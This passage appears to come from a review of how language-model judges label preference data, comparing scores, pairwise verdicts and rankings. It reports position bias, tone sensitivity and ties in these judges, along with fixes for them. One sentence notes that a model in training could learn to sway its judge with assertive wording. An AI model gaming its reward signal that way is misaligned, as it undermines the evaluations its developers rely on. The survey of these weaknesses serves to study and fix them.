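Correlations can be converted too, if the judge's scores and the human scores both follow a normal distribution. With a correlation of r, the probability that they put two randomly chosen answers in the same order is

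$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

GPT-4V's correlation of 0.490 converts to 66% agreement, compared with its 77% on pairs without ties. Gemini's 0.304 converts to 60%, almost the same as its 61.5% on pairs. The conversion is crude because scores from 1 to 5 do not follow a normal distribution, and because the correlation mixes answers to different questions, whereas both answers in a pair respond to the same one. Still, it suggests that pairwise judging had a real advantage over scoring for GPT-4V, and little or none for Gemini.

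Chen and colleagues also put the same questions to each judge six times and counted a verdict as consistent if more than half of the replies were identical. GPT-4V passed this test on 61.1% of scores, 67.5% of pairs and 41.8% of rankings. But the formats offer different numbers of possible replies. A judge that chose at random would pass on 30% of pairs, where it has three options, on about 8% of scores, where it has five, and on only 0.1% of rankings, where it has 24. The narrow lead for pairs over scores is therefore no evidence that pairwise verdicts are more stable, and the result for rankings is better than it looks. (Gemini passed on only 5.4% of scores, fewer than a random judge would, which is hard to square with its habit of giving most answers about a 4.)

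The paper's strongest evidence for pairwise judging comes from asking three annotators whether they agreed with each verdict. They approved 69.9% of GPT-4V's scores, 79.3% of its pairwise verdicts and 62.1% of its rankings. The measure is the same for all three formats, although the answers still differ. It probably favours scores, since a reviewer might accept either a 4 or a 5 for the same answer, so the lead of pairs over scores deserves some weight.

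The lower approval for rankings is harder to interpret because a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise judgments, and a reviewer may reject the whole ranking for one mistake. If every rejected ranking had exactly one pair in the wrong order, people would still have agreed with 94% of the pairs.

The benchmark has nevertheless influenced later designs. *LookBack* (2026) cites it as the reason for testing a pairwise tournament against a single prompt that showed all the answers at once. In both, a small model judged five of its own answers. The tournament took four calls instead of one and raised the average benchmark score slightly, from 60.64 to 61.21.

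### More reasoning, and no image

GPT-4V and Gemini wrote a short analysis before each verdict. Chen and colleagues also tested a prompt with three more steps, in which the judge first worked through the image and the instruction for itself. The longer prompt reduced hallucinations in the judges' analyses on a set of hard cases, but it also reduced agreement with people in every format. Over ten datasets, the correlation between GPT-4V's scores and people's fell from 0.557 to 0.299, its pairwise accuracy with ties fell from 0.683 to 0.563, and the edit distance between its rankings and people's rose from 0.325 to 0.419. Gemini's pairwise accuracy with ties fell from 0.609 to 0.291. The researchers suggest that a judge that misreads the picture in an early step then marks answers down because of its own mistake.

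They also ran the judges on about a tenth of the data without the image, and again with a detailed written description in its place.

| GPT-4V's input | Scores | Pairs with ties | Pairs without ties | Rankings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 0.299 | 0.491 | 0.868 | 0.394 |
| Written description | 0.435 | 0.544 | 0.878 | 0.400 |

GPT-4V picked the right winner in 86.8% of pairs without ties when it had no information about the picture, compared with 77.3% on the full benchmark with the image. The first sample was small and may have been easier, so the difference doesn't show that the image did harm. But the text alone was enough to settle most of these pairs, perhaps because one answer was fuller or more coherent. High pairwise accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a judge has checked the answers against the picture. Scores depended more than pairwise choices did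 on knowing what the picture contained.

When Chen and colleagues tested three text-only models, Llama 2 70B, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, on scoring, all three models' scores correlated less with people's when they had a description than when they had none. For scoring, this is evidence against the paper's suggestion that text-only models could judge multimodal answers if they had good descriptions.

### Judging video and sound as well

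*Judge Anything* repeated the comparison of scoring and pairwise judging across 15 combinations of input and output types, such as answering a question about a video in text or producing sound for a picture. Four models responded to each of 1,500 prompts. Ten expert annotators provided the human verdicts for 6,000 scores and 3,000 pairs, and five proprietary models served as judges.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o agreed with people on 61.2% of pairs and 38.4% of scores when the outputs were text. When the outputs were images, video or sound, the figures were 52.6% and 31.8%. The researchers conclude that judges match people better in pairwise comparison, but the percentages for pairs and scores measure different things. A pairwise verdict has three options, while a score has five and must match the human score exactly, so a judge that always scores one point too high gets no credit for ordering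 the outputs correctly.

In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), four multimodal models rated the attractiveness of faces. They ranked the faces in much the same order as people did but gave higher ratings throughout, so their absolute agreement was poor. Preference pairs depend only on the order, so exact agreement understates how useful such scores would be for making them.

The gap between formats also varied greatly with the medium. With the plain prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 88.5% of pairs and 34.5% of scores for video made from another video. For video made from sound, it agreed slightly more often on scores (50.8%) than on pairs (47.0%). For sound made from video, it agreed on 33.0% of pairs, no better than guessing. Overall, the medium of the output affected agreement more than the medium of the input.

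Changing the prompt often mattered more than changing the format. When Gemini 1.5 Pro worked through a checklist written for each prompt, its exact agreement on scores for text outputs rose from 37.5% to 54.6%, and its pairwise accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.6%. But the same method lowered GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy on generated media from 52.6% to 30.3%, and on images generated from text from 52.5% to 10.5%. GPT-4o had started to choose one of the three possible answers far too often. Judges also tended to declare a tie when the checklist items did not separate the two outputs, whereas people went back to their overall impression.

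### Scores and pairwise verdicts on one measure

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two formats on the same measure, using GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, which are much newer than the judges above. The judges saw a screenshot of a news post and a profile of a reader, and had to predict the reader's arousal (calm or activated), dominance (controlled or in control) and valence (negative or positive) in response to the post, on a scale from 1 to 7.

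In one version, the judge gave each of 4,897 records a direct score. In the other, it compared each record with at least 60 others, and the researchers combined the verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, with a larger change when the result is unexpected. The table shows how often each method put two records in the same order as the readers' ratings, with half a point for a tie. The last column includes only pairs that the readers had rated one point apart.

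| Reaction | Judge | Direct scores | Elo ratings | Gain | Gain, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 70.1% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Arousal | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 68.5% | 70.6% | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Dominance | GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 74.6% | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Dominance | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 69.6% | 73.8% | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Valence | GPT-5.4 | 75.5% | 77.1% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Valence | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 76.5% | 76.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

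Pairwise judging did better in five of the six cases and no worse in the sixth. But it also had advantages unrelated to seeing two records side by side. Each Elo rating draws on at least 60 verdicts, whereas each direct score is a single reply. Elo ratings also rarely tie, while direct scores, which are whole numbers from 1 to 7, often do. If direct scores tied on a quarter of the pairs and a finer scale ordered 60% of those correctly, the accuracy of direct scoring would rise by 2.5 points, more than the whole gain from pairwise judging for arousal.

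The test also differs from ordinary preference labelling, because the judges directly compared only a small fraction of the about 12 million pairs that the 4,897 records form. The result is good evidence that a scale built from many comparisons is slightly better than one direct score per item, but weaker evidence that a single pairwise verdict is better than two direct scores.

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* also asked for single pairwise verdicts on its easy and general pairs, which came from recorded conversations between strangers. It compared these verdicts with the participants' survey answers about how well the conversation had gone.

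| Judge and input | Easy pairs, from scores | Easy pairs, pairwise | General pairs, from scores | General pairs, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, text | 90.3% | 91.0% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, text | 71.4% | 80.0% | 59.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, audio | 86.6% | 76.6% | 62.1% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, text | 94.3% | 55.0% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, audio | 93.6% | 50.0% | 66.3% | 50.0% |

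The researchers conclude that pairwise judging has no clear advantage. The two smallest models did very badly at it, choosing the conversation they saw first about 90% of the time, although their scores for conversations judged one at a time were among the most accurate in the study. The material probably made this worse, because the conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, and comparing two of them is much harder than comparing two captions or two images. For audio, the researchers had to cut the recordings into short pieces and count which conversation won more of them.

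Qwen3.5-27B, which did not have this problem, did slightly better with pairwise judging in both tests. Its gain of 2.0 points on general pairs is about the same as the gain for arousal in Shi and colleagues' study, although with 1,000 pairs it could easily be due to chance. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pairwise judging helps a capable judge slightly but makes one with a strong position bias much worse.

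Other studies that compare formats directly mostly favour pairs. *GEditBench v2* (2026) found substantially higher agreement with people for pairwise verdicts on edited images, on every quality it measured. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), where judges assessed web pages from code and screenshots, the highest agreement of any judge was 70.3%, from GPT-4.1 with pairs. *DramaGrow* (2026) used one model to judge 114 pairs of drama texts and got 85.1% with pairwise comparison and 78.9% with scores, a difference of about seven pairs. None of these studies tests listwise judging on the same measure, so they don't show whether ranking several candidates at once agrees with people less than comparing two.

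### How close the candidates are

If one candidate is clearly better, both formats will usually pick it, so a test made of such pairs cannot show which format agrees better with people. This explains why Qwen3.5-27B scored almost the same in both formats on the easy conversations (90.3% and 91.0%).

Agreement falls as candidates get closer in score. *HandWorldBench* (2026) compared automatic scores for generated videos of hands with people's choices. The higher-scoring video was also people's choice in 88.9% of pairs with a score gap above the median, and in 73.7% of the rest. In *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 3D scenes, the best judge's scores agreed with people on 83.0% of all pairs and 68.6% of those less than ten points apart. This matters for datasets such as VLFeedback, which turned even the smallest difference in score into a preference pair.

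Shi and colleagues found that both methods became less accurate when the readers' ratings were only one point apart, but the gain from pairwise judging stayed about the same. These results don't support the idea that pairwise judging helps most with close candidates by letting the judge look for small differences.

Pairwise verdicts can also be unreliable when candidates are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave pairs of text answers nearly equal scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. The same models still named winners in pairwise judging, but on many questions the winner changed when the researchers asked again. A developer using scores would have dropped many of these pairs as ties or near-ties, while one using a single pairwise verdict for each would have trained a model on essentially random labels.

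### How subjective the task is

People often see no difference where a judge model names a winner. For *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), annotators decided which image in each of 60 pairs expressed a cultural value more strongly. The majority called the two images about the same in 30 pairs, while the majority of three judge models did so in only five. Where people did choose an image, the judges chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. Removing ties from a test hides the judges' failure to recognise them, but the training data will still contain that error.

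Human disagreement also limits how closely any format can agree with people. The annotators in that study agreed with each other on only 54% of pairs, while the judges agreed with each other on 74%. *VisionQ* (2026), which asked judges to compare the outputs of computer vision methods, found that judges agreed with the experts more often on questions where other people also agreed with the experts more often. When people disagree this much, a two-point difference between formats may reflect which people the researchers happened to ask.

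Scores can agree closely with people's judgments when the criterion is specific. In *Devils in Question Relay* (2026), GPT-4.1 was given reference descriptions and scored captions for sound and video. The differences between its scores matched people's pairwise preferences in 89% of cases for sound and 87% for video, while two people agreed with each other in 93% of cases for sound and 90% for video. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) compared scores for text with a scale built from human pairwise choices. On one dataset, the rank correlation with that scale was 0.91 for a model's single scores and 0.85 for experts' direct scores.

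Giving the judge a reference answer can improve agreement with people more than changing the format does. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) converted 1-to-5 scores for text answers into preferences and compared them with human labels. Adding a reference raised the average accuracy of 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%. Accuracy rose less for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were already better judges, from 80.0% to 81.7%.

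Shi and colleagues' results for three reactions fit this, though they are only suggestive. Pairwise judging added little for whether a reader felt positive or negative about a post, which is easy to place on a scale. The gain was about four points for whether the reader felt in control, a much vaguer question. A judge may find it easier to say which of two readers felt more in control than to decide what a score of 5 means.

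### How fine the scale is

Ties put a ceiling on what scores can achieve. If a share t of pairs tie and count for half a point, and the judge orders the remaining pairs correctly with probability a, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - t)\,a + \frac{t}{2}$$

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scored text answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers, and 67% of pairs tied. Even if it had ordered all the remaining pairs correctly, its accuracy could not have exceeded 66.5%. When the judge compared answers pairwise instead, it nearly always named a winner and recovered information missing from the scores.

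Offering more numbers is therefore not enough, because judges do not use them, and it may even reduce agreement with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several scales and found the closest absolute agreement between judges and people on the 0 to 5 scale. Splitting the judgment into parts seems to work better. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) had a judge score 200 pairs of web pages on which people had a clear preference. A single overall score from 1 to 10 gave a draw in 28.5% of pairs. Scoring several qualities separately cut draws to 8.5% and raised agreement with people by 43% relative to the single score.

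A stronger judge does not necessarily give more useful scores either. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges in all three formats on one measure, using a hand-written task reward as the reference instead of human ratings. The stronger judge was 1.4 points more accurate than the weaker one when it ranked a group, but 1.8 points less accurate when it scored the items separately. It scored so many items 0 or 9 that half of the pairs tied, compared with 2.7% when it ranked them. Both judges did better with direct comparison than with scores. In this test, much of the disadvantage of pointwise judging came from how the judge used the scale. Listwise ranking removed nearly all the ties without requiring a separate prompt for each pair.

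## Are single scores or pairwise verdicts easier to sway?

A capable judge agrees with people slightly more often when it compares two answers than when it scores each one alone. But that result comes from ordinary answers, so it is weak evidence of how easily something irrelevant, such as a confident tone or an answer's place in the prompt, can change a verdict.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

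Tripathi and colleagues reworded answers to make them more assertive, or wordier and more academic, or more polite and flattering. The rewording was supposed to leave the content unchanged, so a judge applying its criterion properly should not have changed its verdict. The judges were four open models, two with 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. The judges and tasks were text-only, so the results are only suggestive for judges that also assess images.

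The first experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six older models. A judge compared two answers, and OpenAI's o3-mini then reworded the loser, with instructions not to correct any mistakes. If the reworded answer won the second comparison, the researchers counted a flip. One question is how many people boarded a bus at the terminal. The correct number is 38, but the original answer is 15. In the assertive version, it is "indisputable" that 15 people boarded, and the flattering version opens with thanks to the user for an interesting problem.

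The second experiment used 400 prompts, each combining a question with three formatting rules, such as using bullet points or including a keyword. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then reworded it without (in principle) breaking any. The judges had to assess only whether an answer followed the rules, so the correct verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Flips, scores | Flips, pairwise | Ties on equal answers, scores | Ties on equal answers, pairwise |
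|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Overall, rewording flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of preferences based on scores. Larger judges did no better than smaller ones. Position bias is unlikely to explain the difference, because the judges saw every pair in both orders and the researchers combined the results. Instructions to ignore length and be objective did not help much either, and the judges still preferred wordy answers.

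The 35% probably overstates the effect of tone. Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites flipped 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9% of pairwise preferences, which are surprisingly similar rates for such different styles. All three kinds of rewrite were written by o3-mini, a much better writer than most of the original models. The study had no control in which o3-mini reworded the losing answer plainly, which would have shown how many flips came from better writing. Whole-number scores also make a flip harder, because an answer that trails by one point has to gain two to win and gaining one only produces a tie.

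The second experiment avoids the first problem because GPT-4 wrote both versions, but the two were not always equally good. One published example has a rule against saying "yes" or "no", and the assertive version says "no" twice, so a strict judge should have preferred the original. Still, a few mistakes like this could hardly explain why judges declared ties in 2–7% of comparisons but gave equal scores 85–93% of the time.

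### Robust or merely insensitive?

A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip and would always declare a tie, so the results so far can't distinguish a robust judge from one that misses differences between answers. Tripathi and colleagues' third experiment helps distinguish the two. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, then made only the worse answer more assertive. The judges were the two larger models.

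On this task, single scores and pairwise verdicts both usually identified the better answer when the wording was plain, especially if the worse answer broke several rules. When the worse answer sounded assertive and broke one or two rules, pairwise accuracy fell sharply. The accuracy of single scores hardly changed with the assertive tone.

The test is less informative about small differences in quality, because even the mildest flaw was a failure to follow a third of the instructions, which a simple script could detect. Choosing between two captions that are both mostly accurate is much harder, and scores often tie on such pairs.

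The reported ties could also hide a small, consistent preference for the assertive answer. The researchers describe calculating each score as a probability-weighted average of the seven possible scores. Two such averages would almost never be exactly equal, so the ties presumably come from rounding.

Tripathi and colleagues also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive. The models rose considerably when pairwise verdicts determined the ranking, and less when scores did. Because sounding certain is easier than being right, a model in training could learn to sway the judge the same way.

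### Winners that change when the judge is asked again

Pairwise verdicts can also change when the answers stay the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?*, in which two small OpenAI models picked winners between answers with nearly equal scores, repeated each comparison 50 times on 29 text tasks and collected 50 scores for each answer. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from that model's most common verdict on the same task.

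These averages combine 14 tasks on which only 2.9% of verdicts differed with 15 on which 23.6% did. In the worst case, 56% differed, so no verdict had a majority. A developer who asks only once gets a confident verdict either way and can't tell whether the pair is one on which verdicts often differ.

The scores looked more stable partly because the study averaged 50 of them. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the average gap between the two answers. If a developer scored each answer once and used every gap to label a preference pair, many of those labels would be random too. Requiring a gap of, say, two points would remove many of the random labels, but pairwise verdicts with no scores attached can't be filtered this way.

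Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's replies, cut the disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes the labels more repeatable but no better supported. The study also varied the order of the answers between comparisons, so some of the disagreement may come from position bias rather than randomness.

### Position bias

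Swapping the order of the candidates can change far more verdicts than repeating the question. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, measured both effects with five multimodal judges comparing edited images. Repeating a question reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of decisions, depending on the judge, but swapping the images reversed up to 60.9%, which is more than the half or so that would reverse if a judge chose at random.

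The direction of position bias depends on the judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second answer in both orders 794 times and the first once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far more balanced, choosing the second 68 times and the first 38 times. With images, all five judges tested by Chang and colleagues favoured the option shown first, by between 7 and 43 percentage points.

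The size of a judge's position bias also depends on the material. *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, a reward model for video, changed its preference on 29.9% of pairs in one test set and 10.4% in another when the order of the two videos was swapped. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one test set and apply the same correction to all others.

The easiest remedy is to randomise the order of the answers. This turns the bias into random noise, so it no longer consistently favours one model's answers, but individual labels are still wrong just as often.

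A stricter remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and keep only the pairs where it picks the same winner twice. *Becoming Experienced Judges* reports the figures needed to calculate how well this works for multimodal judges. Each test pair had an image, a question and two answers, and came from either VL-RewardBench (VL, 1,247 pairs) or Multimodal RewardBench (MM, a sample of 1,000). The last column is the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders divided by the share judged consistently.

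| Judge and test | Accuracy, one order | Consistent | Right in both orders | Accuracy on consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, VL | 62.9% | 80.1% | 52.9% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1, MM | 80.8% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, VL | 75.4% | 88.8% | 69.6% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MM | 85.8% | 92.5% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, VL | 47.3% | 49.0% | 32.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MM | 54.0% | 48.2% | 41.9% | 86.9% |

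Discarding pairs where the verdict changes when the answer order is swapped would remove a fifth of the VL-RewardBench pairs for GPT-4.1 and raise accuracy by only three points. GPT-4.1 was consistent but wrong on 27% of all pairs, and swapping cannot detect those errors. The filter worked far better for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose consistent verdicts were as accurate as GPT-4.1's, but it would discard more than half the pairs.

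Position bias alone cannot explain Claude's low accuracy. When a judge picks different winners for the same pair in the two orders, it is right in exactly one of them, so its accuracy in a random order should equal the share of pairs it judges correctly in both orders plus half the share it judges inconsistently. For GPT-4.1 on VL-RewardBench, this gives 62.9%, exactly the reported figure. For Claude, it gives 58.2%, well above the reported 47.3%. The gap may exist because some of Claude's replies contained no usable verdict.

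In the same study, GPT-4.1 rewrote its own judging instructions as it worked through the pairs. When it did this only for pairs whose first verdicts were inconsistent, its consistency on VL-RewardBench rose from 80.1% to 94.0%, but its accuracy rose only from 62.9% to 67.6%. When it did this for every pair, accuracy reached 74.5%, with consistency of 80.5%. A developer who chose between the two versions by consistency alone would have picked the less accurate one.

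Allowing ties complicates the measure further. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts a pair as consistent if the judge picks the same winner in both orders or answers "Equal" both times. By that definition, a judge can improve its consistency just by declaring more ties. When the judges had to pick a winner, the best (GPT-OSS-120B) chose the same position in both orders on 24% of pairs and the worst (DeepSeek-V3.1) on 53%.

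### Keeping the inconsistent pairs

Lee and colleagues' soft labels keep the inconsistent pairs by averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders. Another way is to average the log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is positive when the judge favours candidate A and negative when it favours B. Suppose that the judge's real preference for A is q and that standing first adds a bonus of b. With A first, the log-odds are q + b, and with A second they are q − b. Adding them cancels the bonus:

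$$\frac{(q + b) + (q - b)}{2} = q$$

A judge might have a mild preference for A, q = 0.5, and a strong bias towards the first position, b = 1.5. With A first, the log-odds are 2.0 and the judge gives A a probability of 0.88. With A second, they are −1.0 and the probability is 0.27. The two verdicts contradict each other, so a consistency filter would drop the pair. The average log-odds are 0.5, or a probability of 0.62 that A is better.

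Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.57. With two orders and no tie option, both methods give the same winner, so the choice between them matters only for soft labels or for filtering by confidence. The log-odds version recovers the judge's exact preference if the bonus is the same size in both orders, which may not be true for a given pair.

Combining verdicts from both orders improves accuracy modestly. It made four of Chang and colleagues' five judges 2.3 to 5.7 points more accurate than they were when asked once in random order, but made no difference for the fifth, which had the weakest position bias.

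### Irrelevant cues also move image scores

A pointwise judge sees only one candidate at a time, so it cannot favour whichever comes first, but it can still respond to things unrelated to quality. Huang and colleagues had their five judges score edited images from 1 to 10 for how well the edit followed the instruction, how good it looked, and how well it preserved the rest of the picture. They then added cues such as a caption, a watermark, a small sticker, or a false statement in the prompt that most other evaluators liked the edit.

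The table gives the average change in the instruction score, in points. The noise column gives the larger of the study's two estimates of how far scores moved when the judges reassessed images without any cue.

| Judge | Noise | False majority opinion | Sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.85 | 1.48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 1.13 |
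| VIEScore | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.03 |

The false majority opinion is the clearest evidence of bias because it doesn't change the image. It raised all three ratings for every judge. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 the increases were close in size to the noise, but they were consistently upward, whereas noise moves scores in both directions.

The sticker is more debatable because it was not in the original photograph, so its presence is arguably a failure to preserve the picture. It had larger effects on most judges, and moved GPT-5.5's score for preserving the picture by almost two points. Huang and colleagues had people check whether the cues harmed the requested edit, and counted a failure only if the person answered "yes" rather than "slightly".

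How much a cue damages preference data depends on which candidates carry it. A false majority opinion attached to all four candidates might raise their scores about equally and leave the order intact. A watermark that only one image generator adds would affect only that generator's scores, so its images would be rated higher or lower in the training data because of the watermark.

### The order of the score options

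Scores have their own position bias. Many prompts include a rubric that lists each possible score with a description, so choosing a score resembles answering a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour certain positions in that list, using six open models on text with a scale from 1 to 5.

For each item, the researchers presented the rubric's five scores in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge influenced only by the score descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position bias.

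If a rubric runs from 1 to 5, a judge that favours the last option will tend to give high scores. This would not change the ranking if it raised every candidate's score equally. But when Xu and colleagues ranked four candidates by their average scores over the ten orders of the rubric, and again by their scores in the usual order, the top candidate differed on 15–41% of prompts.

Bias probably explains only part of that figure. Repeating the usual order at temperature zero gives almost the same whole-number score each time, so candidates will often tie for first place. Averaging over ten orders breaks those ties, which can look like a change of winner. This would also explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which had hardly any position bias, still changed its top candidate on 21–38% of prompts.

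A second bias appears when one prompt asks for scores on several criteria. Changing the order of the criteria significantly affected scores in 58 of 60 tests and moved one criterion's average by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. GPT-4V rated helpfulness first and visual faithfulness last throughout VLFeedback, so its scores may contain an unmeasured order effect.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left its bias almost unchanged, and asking it to reason step by step reduced the bias by only 8%. Showing it two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. A finer scale can increase the bias, which roughly doubled for Gemma 3 27B when the scale went from five points to nine.

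The more dependable remedy is to score each candidate under several shuffled rubric orders and average the scores. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with people that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. The extra calls reduce scoring's efficiency advantage over pairwise judging. With four candidates, scoring each under three rubric orders takes 12 calls, the same as comparing every pair in both orders. With eight candidates, it takes 24 calls, against 56 for pairwise judging.

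### What a printed score leaves out

Averaging over a judge's score probabilities breaks ties and can also change the winner. The figures below are invented and cover three answers scored from 1 to 9.

| Answer | Chance of 5 | Chance of 6 | Chance of 7 | Chance of 8 | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.30 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 7 | 6.50 |
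| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | 6.55 |

A and B have the same most likely score, but A's average is 0.8 higher. Ranking by printed score can also put the wrong answer first. C has the highest printed score, although the judge assigns a probability of more than 50% to C deserving a 5 or a 6. C's average is lower than A's and almost the same as B's.

Wang and colleagues found that using the probability-weighted average of a judge's possible scores, instead of its most likely score, raised accuracy on RewardBench, a set of text pairs, from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all of the gain came from pairs whose most likely scores were tied. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

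These results come from judges that gave a score straight away. The average was less useful when the judge wrote a short explanation first, because it then put most of the probability on the score its explanation supported. The spread of GPT-4o's scores fell by more than half. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaging after an explanation gave 72.7% accuracy, no better than the printed score without an explanation. Developers who want written reasons with their labels therefore gain less from averaging.

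If a judge's probabilities aren't available, the developer can approximate the average by collecting several scores at a temperature above zero. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this raised the correlation between Qwen3.5-9B's story scores and human scores from 0.22 to 0.31, but did not reduce the bias towards certain positions in the rubric.

With averaging, it is again unclear whether scores are robust to tone. Tripathi and colleagues found that plain and assertive answers tied on printed scores, but averages would reveal any slight preference the judge had for the assertive answer. A pipeline that turns every gap into a preference pair would then pass that preference on to the model. Requiring a minimum gap would reduce this risk but would also lose some of the genuine small differences that averaging recovers. None of these studies measures how unrounded averages respond to an assertive rewording.

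### Training a judge to agree with itself

A judge's scores often contradict its own pairwise verdicts. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model, by training it in three stages on about 16,000 examples. In the first, the model learned to reproduce written judgments that followed a stated rubric. In the second, DPO trained it to prefer unbiased judgments to ones that depended on order, length or formatting. In the third, the model scored and compared the same answers, and GRPO rewarded it when the scores and pairwise verdict agreed.

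On the researchers' own test set, the 8-billion-parameter version's scores agreed with its pairwise verdicts 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the model it was built on. The rates for seven other models ranged from 46.0% to 54.2%. The gain is fairly small for a method aimed directly at this problem, and about a third of the judgments still conflicted. The test set also came from the same process as the training data, which probably raised the new model's agreement rate.

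A judge that preferred assertive answers in both formats would be perfectly consistent, so Yang and colleagues also compared their judge with people. On PandaLM, a text benchmark with human labels, it matched the human labels 76.8% of the time, up from 69.6% before training. Without the third training stage, which rewards agreement between formats, it matched them 74.5% of the time, so that stage seems to have added about two points. The paper doesn't report how often the two formats agreed without that stage, so it is unclear how much of the gain in consistency came from it.

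The improvement was smaller on multimodal tasks. Average accuracy on Chen and colleagues' benchmark rose from 67.2% to 69.5%, with gains on six of the ten datasets and losses on three.

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, combined the formats differently, for a text judge that assesses only one answer at a time. They took an answer that met a criterion, had another model write a similar one that failed it (or the reverse), and kept the pair only if a third model picked the right answer whichever order the two appeared in. Adding these pairs to training on single answers raised the judge's average score on six criteria from 87.9 to 90.4 out of 100. Training on the pairs alone gave only 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5. FairJudge was also trained on both formats, and its developers did not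 test whether either one alone would have produced the same gains.

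## Does adding a candidate change which one the judge prefers?

A listwise judge sees every candidate at once, so adding an image can affect its choice between the others. Chang and colleagues give an example with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open multimodal model. It saw three images for one prompt, A, B and C, and picked A, which people had also ranked first. The researchers then added D, an image made for a different prompt, which the model had rated 1.1 out of 10 when it judged D alone. With D included, the model picked B with near certainty.

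Candidate-set sensitivity, where adding a candidate changes which of two others the judge prefers, is a problem for preference labels because chance often decides which candidates appear together. In VLFeedback, for example, each instruction's answers came from models picked at random from a pool of twelve. If adding a poor answer can turn "A over B" into "B over A", the label depends partly on which models were picked. Pointwise and pairwise judging avoid this because the judge never sees a third candidate.

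### The condition a consistent judge would meet

The study tests a condition for rational choice that the economist Amartya Sen set out in 1971. If w(S) is the candidate a judge picks from a set S, then after D joins the set,

$$w(S \cup \{D\}) \in \{w(S), D\}$$

When D is added, the judge may keep its winner or switch to D, but it may not switch to a candidate it had already rejected. A judge that ranked candidates by any fixed measure of quality would always meet this condition.

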